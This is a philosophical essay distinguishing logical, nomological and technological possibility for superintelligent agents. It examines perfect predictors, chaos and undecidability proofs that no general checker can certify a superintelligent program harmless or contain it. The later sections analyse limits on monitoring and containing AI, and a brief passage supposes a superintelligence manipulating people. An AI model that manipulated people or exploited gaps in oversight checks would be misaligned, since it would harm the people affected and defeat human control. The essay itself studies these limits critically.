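# Logical, Nomological and Technological Possibility in Claims about Superintelligent Agents

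## Three grades of possibility and what rules each out

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Such an agent can still make mistakes and lack answers to many questions. People have long argued about whether one could exist, and much of the argument depends on what "possible" means.

The sentence "a superintelligent agent is possible" can mean three things. It may mean that the description of such an agent contains no contradiction, which is a claim of logical possibility. It may mean that the laws of nature permit such an agent, whether or not anyone could ever make one, which is a claim of nomological possibility. Or it may mean that people could build one with certain methods and a certain budget by a certain date, which is a claim of technological possibility. Someone can accept that physics allows such an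 agent and still deny that anyone will manage to build one this century, so two people who call it "possible" and "impossible" may be using the words in different senses rather than disagreeing.

The word is just as ambiguous elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims about what cannot be or must not be done, each true on some reading. Nobody can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The laws of physics allow that trip, since a satellite in low orbit covers the same distance, about 5,600 kilometres, in about twelve minutes.

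### The definitions and how they nest

For all three grades, a description D is possible relative to a set of constraints C if no contradiction follows from D and C together. For logical possibility, C contains only logic, including mathematics and the meanings of words. For nomological possibility, C also contains the actual laws of nature. For technological possibility, C further includes the methods people have, the resources they may use and the date by which they must finish. The description also changes from "a thing of this kind exists" to "people make a thing of this kind by then, using those methods", and making one by fluke does not count.

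The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this way of defining one kind of necessity from another "relativization" to a class of propositions. Kit Fine objects that following from the laws of nature is not what gives those laws their special status, so the definition may pick out the right cases without explaining what nomological necessity is. The definition is still adequate for sorting claims about machines, which only requires picking out the right cases.

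One could define necessity relative to the truths in some particular book, but nobody would call the result a kind of necessity. The encyclopedia's tentative explanation is that human interests determine which sets of constraints count as kinds of necessity. Technological possibility depends on such interests more than logical or nomological possibility does, because no fact about the world makes one budget or deadline the right one. So the claim that "people could build a superintelligent agent" is incomplete until the speaker says with what resources and by when.

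Each set of constraints contains the one before it, so the grades nest. Whatever is technologically possible is nomologically possible, and whatever is nomologically possible is logically possible. Two rules of inference follow:

- Impossibility passes from the wider grade to the narrower. If a contradiction follows from D by logic alone, it still follows after one adds the laws of nature and a budget, because extra premises never cancel a derivation.
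- Possibility passes only from the narrower grade to the wider. If D is consistent with logic, the laws and the budget, it is consistent with any part of that list.

Logical possibility does not imply nomological possibility, and nomological possibility does not imply technological possibility. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with the laws of nature, yet it is logically possible, since Newton's mechanics has no speed limit and is not contradictory as a result. The one-hour trip to New York is beyond present aircraft but well within physical law. Philosophers call the general problem of getting from one kind of possibility to another the "navigation question", which Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner distinguish from the question of how anyone comes to know about possibility in the first place. The relations among these three grades are easy to state, but people still infer that nature forbids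 something because nobody can build it, or that somebody could build it because it involves no contradiction.

Some limits, such as intractability, fall between the nomological and technological grades. A machine could solve an intractable problem in principle, but every general method is believed to need time that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size.

### What each kind of evidence can do

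The safest evidence that something is possible is an actual example, or existence proof. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that even an extreme sceptic about possibility ought to accept the step from "there is one" to "there could be one". If people made the example, it establishes all three grades of possibility, at least for the methods and money they used. A natural example, such as the human brain for human-level intelligence, establishes only logical and nomological possibility.

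Different kinds of evidence against possibility vary greatly in strength. A reductio proof assumes that the thing exists and derives a contradiction. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number is the classic case. Suppose there were a largest prime. Then one could list all the primes, p₁, p₂, up to pₙ, multiply them together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the supposedly complete list is missing a prime. The proof rules out a largest prime under any budget and any laws of physics.

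Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime excludes only the description "the largest prime". "The largest prime that anyone has written down so far" still describes a number. People who have heard only a slogan version of the proof can easily miss this difference.

A no-go law is a law or theorem of physics that forbids a kind of process, given its premises. The ban on faster-than-light signals shows how the premises enter. Suppose a signal travels at speed u, greater than the speed of light c, and takes a time Δt to arrive. According to special relativity, an observer who moves in the same direction at speed v measures the interval between departure and arrival as

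Δt′ = γΔt(1 − uv/c²),

where γ is a positive number that depends on v. With u at twice the speed of light and v at nine tenths of it, the bracket equals −0.8. For this observer the signal arrives before it leaves. If the observer can answer with a signal that is just as fast by the observer's own measurements, the answer reaches the original sender before the question has gone out.

The argument assumes special relativity, including the principle that the same laws hold for every uniformly moving observer, and that nobody receives an answer to a message not yet sent. A physicist can avoid the conclusion by supposing that one state of motion is privileged, so that signals can travel faster than light only relative to it, but this means giving up a very well-tested principle. A no-go law therefore excludes something as firmly as the evidence supports its premises. The evidence for special relativity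 is very strong, but this is still a different kind of exclusion from Euclid's.

Engineering failures are even weaker grounds for ruling something out. In 1900 nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine had broken loose from its guide rails and crashed in 1894, and Clément Ader's third craft had failed its trial for the French army in 1897. These failures were inductive evidence against the methods tried, so people had reason to expect little from another heavy steam-powered machine with poor steering. But they were almost no evidence that the laws of nature ruled out heavier-than-air flight, since birds could already do it. In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew with a light petrol engine and a mechanism that twisted the wings to control roll.

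Whether a powered aeroplane was technologically possible in 1900 depends on which constraints we count. Shops already sold spruce, muslin and petrol engines. The answer is probably no if "methods" covers only what people then knew about wings, propellers and control, but it may well be yes if "methods" covers anything a perfectly informed builder could have done with the materials of the day. People who disagree about AI timelines often don't say which of these meanings they intend.

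### Scope

A claim's grade is the strength of the exclusion, and its scope is what the claim covers, which may be one design, every design with a certain property, or every method of building one.

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked straightedge do not suffice to divide every angle into three equal parts. This is narrower than the folklore claim that it is impossible to trisect an angle. A 60-degree angle, for example, cannot be trisected with these tools. Trisecting it requires constructing a length equal to the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a root of the equation 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. This equation has degree three and does not factor into simpler polynomials with rational coefficients, and compass and straightedge can produce a root of such an equation only if its degree is a power of two.

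The proof is a reductio, as strong as Euclid's, and it covers every procedure that uses only a compass and straightedge, including those nobody has thought of yet. But it doesn't apply to the right angle, which anyone can trisect with those two tools. It also doesn't apply to other tools. Archimedes had a method that trisects any angle using a ruler with two marks. And an angle of 20 degrees exists, even though a compass and straightedge can't construct it. Someone who took the slogan literally would get all three of these wrong.

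If everything that fits description A also fits a looser description B, then A is impossible whenever B is, and B is possible whenever A is. Let A be "an agent that answers every question correctly and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task", and let B be "a superintelligent agent". A proof that A is contradictory does not show that B is impossible, because B allows wrong answers. Nor does showing that B is possible show that A is. Treating a refutation of A as a refutation of B is a mistake at any grade of possibility, even when the proof against A is flawless.

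The burden of proof is also uneven, because one example shows that a kind of thing is possible, while showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every case. A looser description of a superintelligent agent therefore makes its possibility easier to defend and harder to refute.

### Knowledge, logic and the incomplete atlas

People also use "possible" in an epistemic sense, to mean that something may be true "for all we know". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that, given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow. Epistemic possibility varies from person to person, since one person's evidence may rule out what another's leaves open.

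Something is epistemically possible if it may be true for all anyone knows. This is not a fourth, wider grade around the other three, because some things are epistemically possible but logically impossible, and others are logically possible but known to be false. In 1990, for all any mathematician knew, there were positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, showed that such numbers had never been logically possible. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a stricter notion of epistemic possibility, which assumes ideal reasoning and would have ruled them out from the start.) John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, but this is not epistemically possible because everyone knows that he did not.

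"Nobody has shown that superintelligence is impossible" describes the state of research and doesn't establish that a superintelligent agent is logically, nomologically or technologically possible. "Nobody knows how to build one" also describes the state of research, but it bears on technological possibility if that grade is defined by the methods people know today.

Philosophers also recognise metaphysical possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* describes as consistency with the laws of metaphysics. It is narrower than logical possibility, and the laws of nature do not restrict it. A prime number that is also a prime minister, Alvin Plantinga's example, contradicts no rule of formal logic but seems metaphysically impossible.

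Examples like Plantinga's have led some philosophers to think poorly of logical possibility. Peter van Inwagen, in "Modal Epistemology" (1998), denies that it is a kind of possibility at all. He compares it to a map, in an analogy that *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) retells. The map marks some islands as uninhabitable, marks none as habitable and makes no claim to be complete. One could call every unmarked island "cartographically habitable", but that label would give no reason to think anyone could live there. Similarly, deriving a contradiction reliably rules a thing out, but the absence of a contradiction does not show that the thing is possible. One can still use the term "logically possible", as most people do, provided one remembers this limitation.

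### Why imagining an agent does not show that it is possible

People easily follow novels and films about superintelligent machines, but this does not by itself show that such machines are possible. Stephen Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?" (1993) gives an influential account of when imagination supports a belief about possibility. Roughly, one has to imagine a world that appears possible and in which the claim appears true. As Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain this requirement, imagining a world with a perfect being involves filling in further properties of that being, not merely supposing that it exists.

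Van Inwagen accepts this standard and argues that people cannot meet it for things remote from ordinary experience. His best-known example is iron that is transparent to visible light. Someone imagines a scientist at a Nobel ceremony, who thanks those who stood by him during the long search for transparent iron and then holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. In van Inwagen's view, this person has imagined a world but has not settled whether it contains transparent iron, since the scene would fit a hoax or a comedy sketch just as well. Imagining transparent iron itself would require the level of detail that physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

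Van Inwagen makes the same complaint about naturally purple cows, in a passage quoted in *Modal epistemology made concrete*. He says philosophers happily declare such cows possible without asking whether there is a chemically possible purple pigment, or whether DNA could contain the instructions for making it and placing it in the coat and still be cow DNA. According to Visser (2019), van Inwagen thinks that philosophers who believe they can conceive of transparent iron "are fooling themselves".

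A superintelligent agent in a film is in the same position as the chunk of glass. The audience sees a machine announce a cure for cancer and outmanoeuvre every general in the Pentagon. The scene shows these results, but usually not how the machine computes them, how much energy that takes or where its information comes from. The same footage could show a machine with a hidden team of human experts, or one that had been extraordinarily lucky. So the viewer has imagined impressive outputs, but not necessarily a superintelligent agent that produces them.

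Van Inwagen also holds that appeals to remote possibilities tend to end in stalemate, and the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* illustrates this with two symmetrical arguments about the soul. One starts from "it is possible that I exist and nothing material exists" and concludes that I am not a material thing. The other starts from "it is possible that I exist and nothing immaterial exists" and concludes that I am. Both premises are about equally easy to imagine, but at least one must be false. Superintelligence allows a similar pair. One can imagine that the actual laws of nature let minds go far beyond the human level, or that they stop every mind not far above it. At least one of these pictures must be wrong about the laws, and imagining them doesn't show which.

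Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument relies on Yablo's account, which assumes that a thing is possible exactly when there is a possible world that contains it. They think it far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. *Modal epistemology made concrete* raises the worry that the demand for detail would also rule out the everyday claims that van Inwagen wants to keep. He grants, for example, that we know a certain table could have stood two feet to the left, though nobody who says so has imagined the table molecule by molecule.

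The worry about everyday claims seems the more damaging one for a general theory of how people know what is possible, but it matters much less for the imagined superintelligence. People are confident about the table because they have seen many similar tables moved, whereas nobody has superintelligent agents to compare. After rejecting van Inwagen's route, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri defend a weaker thesis that they consider strong enough to support his practical advice about arguments that start from remote possibilities.

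Van Inwagen's test of imagination is also easier than the one most claims about machines require. In a passage Mallozzi quotes in *What Is Absolute Modality?*, he says that his question about transparent iron concerns "absolute possibility" and not only what the actual laws of nature allow. Anyone who wants to show by imagination that physics permits a superintelligent agent must also imagine it operating under the actual laws. If people can't imagine something in enough detail to show that it is absolutely possible, they can't show by imagination that physics permits it either. Failing to imagine something also doesn't prove that it is impossible, since hardly anyone in 1800 could have pictured a working television.

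People can still know some things about remote possibilities. Van Inwagen's list of what people can know about possibility includes the truths of logic and mathematics, the principle that whatever is actual is possible, and whatever follows from these together with facts about how the world is put together. A case for or against superintelligent agents can draw on all of these. Imagination can help too, chiefly when someone fills in the details that a film leaves out. Sometimes those details contradict each other, which is a start towards proving that nothing could fit the description.

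## The agent that predicts everything

The details of an agent that foresees everything begin to conflict once we ask how it would share a world with other machines, although such an agent is easy to imagine. The best-known description of one comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and can analyse all this data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

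Laplace used the intelligence to illustrate determinism. A universe is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Someone who knew that state and the laws, and who could calculate without limit, would seem able to work out everything that will happen afterward. So determinism seems to make a perfect predictor nomologically possible. Laplace did not claim that anyone could build one. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reproduces the rest of the passage, where he says that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* suggests that he probably had God in mind.

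Determinism is less secure than Laplace thought. The encyclopedia describes John Norton's example, in which a ball rests at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever, but also to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Whether quantum mechanics is deterministic is also in dispute. But perfect prediction faces problems even if we assume determinism.

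### The box that does the opposite

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a "counterpredictive device", a machine that does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. Her example is a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if told that it will flash green, and green if told that it will flash red. The box is deterministic, and almost anyone could build one with a switch and two bulbs or write one in a few lines of code, so it is logically, nomologically and technologically possible.

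Suppose the predictor and the box are in the same universe. At noon the predictor must tell the box which colour it will flash a minute later. Let P be the colour the predictor announces and A the colour the box flashes.

1. The box receives P and works as designed. If P is green, A is red. If P is red, A is green. In both cases A ≠ P.
2. The predictor is right, so A = P.
3. These two results contradict each other.

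So the following three conditions can't all hold:

- The prediction is correct.
- The box receives the prediction before it flashes.
- The box works.

Any two of these conditions can hold without the third. A correct prediction can reach a box with a jammed switch, a working box can receive a wrong prediction, and a correct prediction about a working box can stay in a sealed envelope.

The predictor can't succeed by anticipating the reversal. If it works out that the box will respond to "green" by flashing red, and so announces "red" instead, the box flashes green. Ismael points out that more time and computing power don't help either, because the box always acts in response to the announcement.

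This reductio conclusively rules out an agent whose announcements are guaranteed to be correct, whoever receives them, in any universe where somebody could build a working box and give it the announcements. It does not show that "a perfect predictor" is a contradictory description on its own. It is logically possible for a universe to contain a perfect predictor and no such boxes, or for every box to happen to break at the crucial moment.

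Ismael also gives a version without a box, in which someone asks an oracle whether the reply it is about to display will be "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because the reply is not "no", and if it displays "no", it is wrong because the reply is "no". An agent that must reply "yes" or "no" therefore can't answer every question correctly, whatever the laws of nature are.

### Predictors that survive

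The predictor can predict the box's flash correctly if it doesn't tell the box its prediction. Suppose the predictor writes "red" on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope, and then somebody else tells the box "green". The box flashes red, as predicted.

The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued earlier, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), that keeping a prediction secret is not always enough to protect it. He imagines a person who has to choose between several options and wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. She has all the information the predictor is using, and the time and computing power to work out what follows from it. So she repeats the predictor's calculation, finds out what it predicts and does something else, even though the predictor never revealed its prediction. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, and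 he compared this to Gödel's theorem in logic. Strengthening a formal system lets mathematicians prove more, but there is always a new formula that the stronger system can't prove. Similarly, he thought, more knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible but leaves others impossible.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument has a hidden premise: the predictor and the person who wants to avoid prediction can both finish their calculations, even though each must account for the other's. If, for example, each needs more computing power than the other has, they can't both finish. If the avoider runs out of time, she never learns the prediction and may well fulfil it. If the predictor runs out of time, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept that both can always finish. They accept only that for every predictor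 there is some possible avoider who would defeat it. It doesn't follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor, just as it doesn't follow from "every number has a larger number" that one number is larger than all the others.

The red and green box avoids this dispute because it receives the prediction and doesn't need to calculate anything. But Scriven notes that someone trying to prove predictors wrong can defeat at most one fewer of them than there are options. If one predictor says "red" and another says "green", one of them will be right whichever colour the box produces.

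Announcing a prediction does not always make it false. Suppose that when a newspaper forecasts a turnout of p per cent, some people decide that their votes won't matter, so that the actual turnout is 80 − p/2 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent produces a turnout of 50 per cent, but a forecast of 53⅓ per cent produces a turnout of exactly 53⅓ per cent. A forecaster who takes the effect of the announcement into account can therefore still be right. No announcement about the box can be right, because it has only two outputs and gives the one that wasn't announced. Many forecasts don't need this adjustment. Ismael observes that a forecaster can all but ignore such effects when predicting the tides in New Zealand, whereas they can be very disruptive in elections and stock markets.

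A predictor outside the universe also survives. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers made much of this in 2010. Their point, which Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, endorses, is that a prediction made inside the universe is itself a physical event there. Call a predictor embedded if it is part of the universe it predicts, and external if it is not. In a deterministic universe, the starting state S₀ fixes both the embedded predictor's announcement and the box's flash:

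P = g(S₀) and A = h(S₀).

For the announcement to be correct, P must also equal A. Both values are already fixed, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. When the box receives the announcement, they always differ. An external predictor makes a separate prediction, P*, which is not an event in the universe and which the box can't receive. The external predictor can set P* equal to h(S₀) and always be right. It can also predict which wrong colour the embedded predictor will announce.

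Laplace's claim is true of an external predictor with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. But such a predictor can't intervene in the universe without becoming part of what it has to predict, and any machine that people build would be part of the universe from the start.

The box does not rule out a predictor that is merely very good, either. Such a predictor might forecast eclipses, epidemics and share prices far better than any human and still be wrong about the box every time it had to announce a colour. A child would be wrong just as often, so failing at this task does not show how well a predictor would do at others.

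### Why no part of the universe has all the data

The contradiction shows that something must go wrong when a would-be perfect predictor talks to the box, but it doesn't show what. It would be strange if the box always broke down. Ismael compares this to stories in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather but always slips on a banana peel or finds his gun jammed. Ordinary physical laws don't guarantee such accidents, so she looks for a reason an embedded predictor could never have the knowledge that Laplace gave his intelligence.

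Ismael starts with a universe that obeys Newton's laws. Suppose the predictor lists every event it knows about up to noon. However long the list is, it doesn't determine what the box will do a moment later, because Newton's laws also permit a universe with all the same events and one additional object that exerts a force on the box and changes the result. The list determines the future only if one adds that nothing else exists. According to Ismael, no part of the universe can establish this by collecting more facts, because each new fact only shows that something exists.

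Special relativity makes the argument more precise. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by earlier events from which light has had time to arrive. These make up the event's past light cone. Suppose the predictor announces its prediction at noon and the box beside it flashes one second later. Of everything happening at eleven o'clock, only events within one light-hour of the room can affect the announcement, but events up to one light-hour and one light-second away can affect the flash. The difference is a shell about 300,000 kilometres thick. No information from the shell can reach the predictor by noon, but a burst of radiation from it could reach the box before the flash is due and disrupt its circuits.

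Choosing a time earlier than eleven o'clock moves the shell further out but doesn't remove it. The shell gets thinner as the prediction gets closer to the flash, and it disappears only when no time is left between the two, when the predictor is no longer predicting anything.

Ismael goes further and denies that the events in the shell are already settled at noon and merely unknown to the predictor. Her reason is that in relativity there is no objective fact about whether these events happen before or after the announcement, since observers who move differently disagree about the order. In her view, information about the total state of the universe amounts to information from the future. One can reject this account of what is "settled" and still accept that signals from the shell arrive too late.

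The light-cone argument is a no-go argument about as secure as special relativity, but it rules out only certainty. Radiation from deep space hardly ever disturbs a box with two bulbs, so a predictor that ignores this possibility will almost always be right, provided it does not reveal its prediction.

Dorst objects that the argument leaves part of the puzzle unexplained, partly because it depends on the particular laws. He imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule uses each cell's neighbours to determine whether it will be occupied at the next step. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might explore all of it and work out its total state at some past moment. Dorst also worries that Ismael's standard for knowledge is too strict. It seems to imply that nobody can know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100,000 tonnes,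 because this too is a claim about everything that exists.

His main objection, which seems right, concerns guessing. Suppose a predictor in the Newtonian universe has listed everything about some past moment and guesses that the list is complete. If it then applies the right laws and makes no mistakes, its prediction should be correct, but the box will still make the prediction false. Ismael may have shown that the predictor can't know it has all the data, but the contradiction only requires that it has them, by luck or otherwise.

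Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view, named after David Hume, that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe and don't make anything happen. The predictor's announcement and the box's contrary flash are both part of that history. So if the predictor had the right data and calculated correctly, the supposed laws it used can't be a true summary of what happens. Dorst concedes that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, and he leaves open whether that is consistent with relativity.

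Other philosophers doubt that the puzzle needs this much metaphysics. Dorst reports that Garrett and Joaquin think a logical impossibility needs no further explanation. Gijsbers, writing in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2021, does want an explanation of why determinism doesn't guarantee predictability. As Dorst describes it, he draws on the puzzle's similarity to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. These disagreements matter for theories of natural law, but they don't affect which predictors are possible, because the three conditions are incompatible whichever explanation is correct.

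### How fast small errors grow

The box can defeat only predictors that communicate with it, but chaos also limits those that don't. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that most of the information from initial measurements becomes useless for predicting it fairly soon.

Heninger (2023) wrote *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He simplifies the game to three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. There is no friction, and the ball keeps the same speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

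Consider two parallel paths that the ball might take, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved disk at slightly different places, where its surface points in slightly different directions. Let δ be the difference between these directions and θ the angle at which the ball meets the disk, measured from the perpendicular. Then d = R cos θ × δ. The bounce doubles the difference, so the paths leave at an angle of 2δ to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Lδ apart. Since cos θ is at most 1, this gives

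new distance ≥ (2L/R) × d = 5d.

The uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the predictor can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from setting the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. That overstates the quantum limit. Fixing the position more precisely does make the velocity less certain, but the effect is very small for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the smallest useful uncertainty near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Twelve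 is the right figure for errors the size of an atom, and real tables and launchers are much less precise than that.

The correction improves the starting precision by a factor of ten million, but it lets the predictor forecast only ten more bounces. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns and apply the same reasoning to the weather. They say forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. In simple chaotic systems, one can often forecast the statistics of the motion reliably even when the details are unpredictable, but in more complicated systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

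Chaos does not make perfect prediction contradictory. The equations for the pinball are deterministic, so someone with infinitely precise measurements could predict the ball's path forever. The limit is physical, because real measurements have finite precision. How widely this limit applies is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that any natural system is more than approximately chaotic.

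Heninger and Johnson think chaos may make some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They also say it is unknown how far chaos in the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. A reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, grants that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would prevent it from outsmarting humanity. Similarly, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* distinguishes lacking omniscience from having little room to improve on humans. A machine that could follow a pinball for nine bounces when the best human managed two would be far better at prediction than any person, but it would still lose track of the ball soon afterwards.

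Good pinball players avoid having to predict a long series of bounces. As Heninger describes, professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and stay away from the chaotic parts of the table. An agent with superhuman foresight could likewise choose plans that don't depend on events it can't predict. No agent inside the universe can be certain of everything that will happen, or guarantee a correct announcement to every listener, but a superintelligent agent doesn't need to do either, because it only has to far exceed the best humans.

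## Undecidability proofs about superintelligent programs

A programmer can write a program that does the opposite of whatever another program predicts it will do, just as Ismael's box flashes whichever colour was not announced. In 1936 Alan Turing used this idea to prove a limit on what any computer can work out about programs. Later authors applied his result to superintelligent machines and concluded that nobody could be sure such machines are harmless or predict what they will do. Turing's proof is a reductio as strong as Euclid's, so the dispute is mostly about how far his result applies.

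### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running it and waiting isn't enough, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose a program H solved this problem, always finishing and always giving the right answer. One could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own code, and does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. Now give D its own code:

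- If D stops, H's answer about D was "runs forever", which is wrong.
- If D runs forever, H's answer about D was "stops", which is also wrong.

So H can't exist. D contains a copy of H, so it can compute the prediction without receiving it from outside. Scriven's avoider tried to do the same, and Lewis and Richardson objected that she might run out of time. That objection fails here because H always finishes, by assumption, and Turing put no limit on D's time or memory.

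A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. People can still answer such a question for many programs. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, shows that a program that searches for a counterexample and stops only when it finds one will run forever.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the halting problem to prove a theorem about harm. They assume a completely precise definition of harming humans, then consider a checker that takes any program R and input D, always finishes, and correctly outputs whether running R on D will harm humans.

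Let HarmHumans be some routine that harms people and takes a finite time. With it, one can write a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. It runs HarmHumans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops on I. It therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I, so anyone with the checker could run it on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

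The proof is sound, and it applies to every checker that is itself a program, however intelligent. It therefore rules out a superintelligent agent that can tell, for every program, whether the program is harmful. A superintelligent agent doesn't need this ability, just as it doesn't need perfect prediction.

The proof does not require the checked program to be intelligent, and HaltHarm is only two lines long. To apply the proof to superintelligent machines, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, that its possible inputs include everything such a simulator could run, and that its programming language contains an instruction that harms humans.

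This assumption is too weak for the conclusion. A website that runs whatever code visitors submit and prints the result can simulate any program, but its simulations never trigger a harmful instruction. The halting problem makes a machine's harmfulness undecidable only if the machine is disposed to do harm when a simulated program stops, as HaltHarm is. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so a disciplined clerk meets the first part of the assumption just as a superintelligence does. Employers can still judge particular clerks without a procedure that works for every possible clerk.

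IMDEA Networks, the research institute of one of the authors, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The theorem shows only that a single general checker is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues published the journal version in January 2021. In the abstract, they claim that "total containment" is impossible in principle, where the preprint had "such containment".

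The theorem also does not bear on whether superintelligent machines are possible. Yuan (2021), reporting for the AI news site Synced, quotes Alfonseca as saying that people may never reach AGI, a machine that matches humans across cognitive tasks, and that the theorem "will become just a theoretical exercise" if they don't.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a checker that must give a definite, correct answer for every program. Suppose the checker may also answer "unknown". In a simplified language where only the HarmHumans instruction can hurt anyone, it could read a program's code, output "harmless" if that instruction doesn't appear, and output "unknown" otherwise. It would always finish and never be wrong. It would output "unknown" for HaltHarm, and also for harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

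The theorem also does not apply to particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard undecidable questions are with "busy beavers", very small abstract machines that run for as long as possible, or write as many symbols as possible, before stopping. The longest run then known for a machine with five working states and two symbols was 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 researchers believed that about 40 other machines of that size would never stop, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that none of the nearly 17 trillion possible machines of that size runs longer before stopping. The general question remains undecidable, and known methods still cannot settle some six-state machines.

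One can also restrict the class of programs. Formal verification proves that programs meet their specifications. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, but think it can't help with superintelligent machines. They say people would program these machines in languages that can express any program, equip them with powerful sensors and give them the state of the world as input.

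The point about languages doesn't show much, because people can choose to write programs that they know how to prove things about. In 2009, for example, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and hardware work. seL4 is written in C, a language in which one could also write HaltHarm. The point about the state of the world is more serious, because nobody has a complete specification of harmless behaviour in the real world. But this is an engineering difficulty, and the halting problem doesn't show that it is insurmountable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, likewise maintains that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

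Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's input-output behavior, and intelligence probably isn't one of them. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, its outputs would be the same, but few people would call it as intelligent. If speed matters to intelligence, Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox doesn't conclude that intelligence is decidable, since some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable.

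A simpler reply is that people can recognise intelligence in some programs even if no procedure can recognise it in every possible program. Spectators in 1997 didn't need such a procedure to tell that IBM's Deep Blue played chess better than they did.

### Programs that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same negative result and look for a class of programs that avoids it. They imagine a "judge", a function that takes an AI system's input and output and correctly classifies the output as acceptable or not. They call a system aligned if the judge would accept its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

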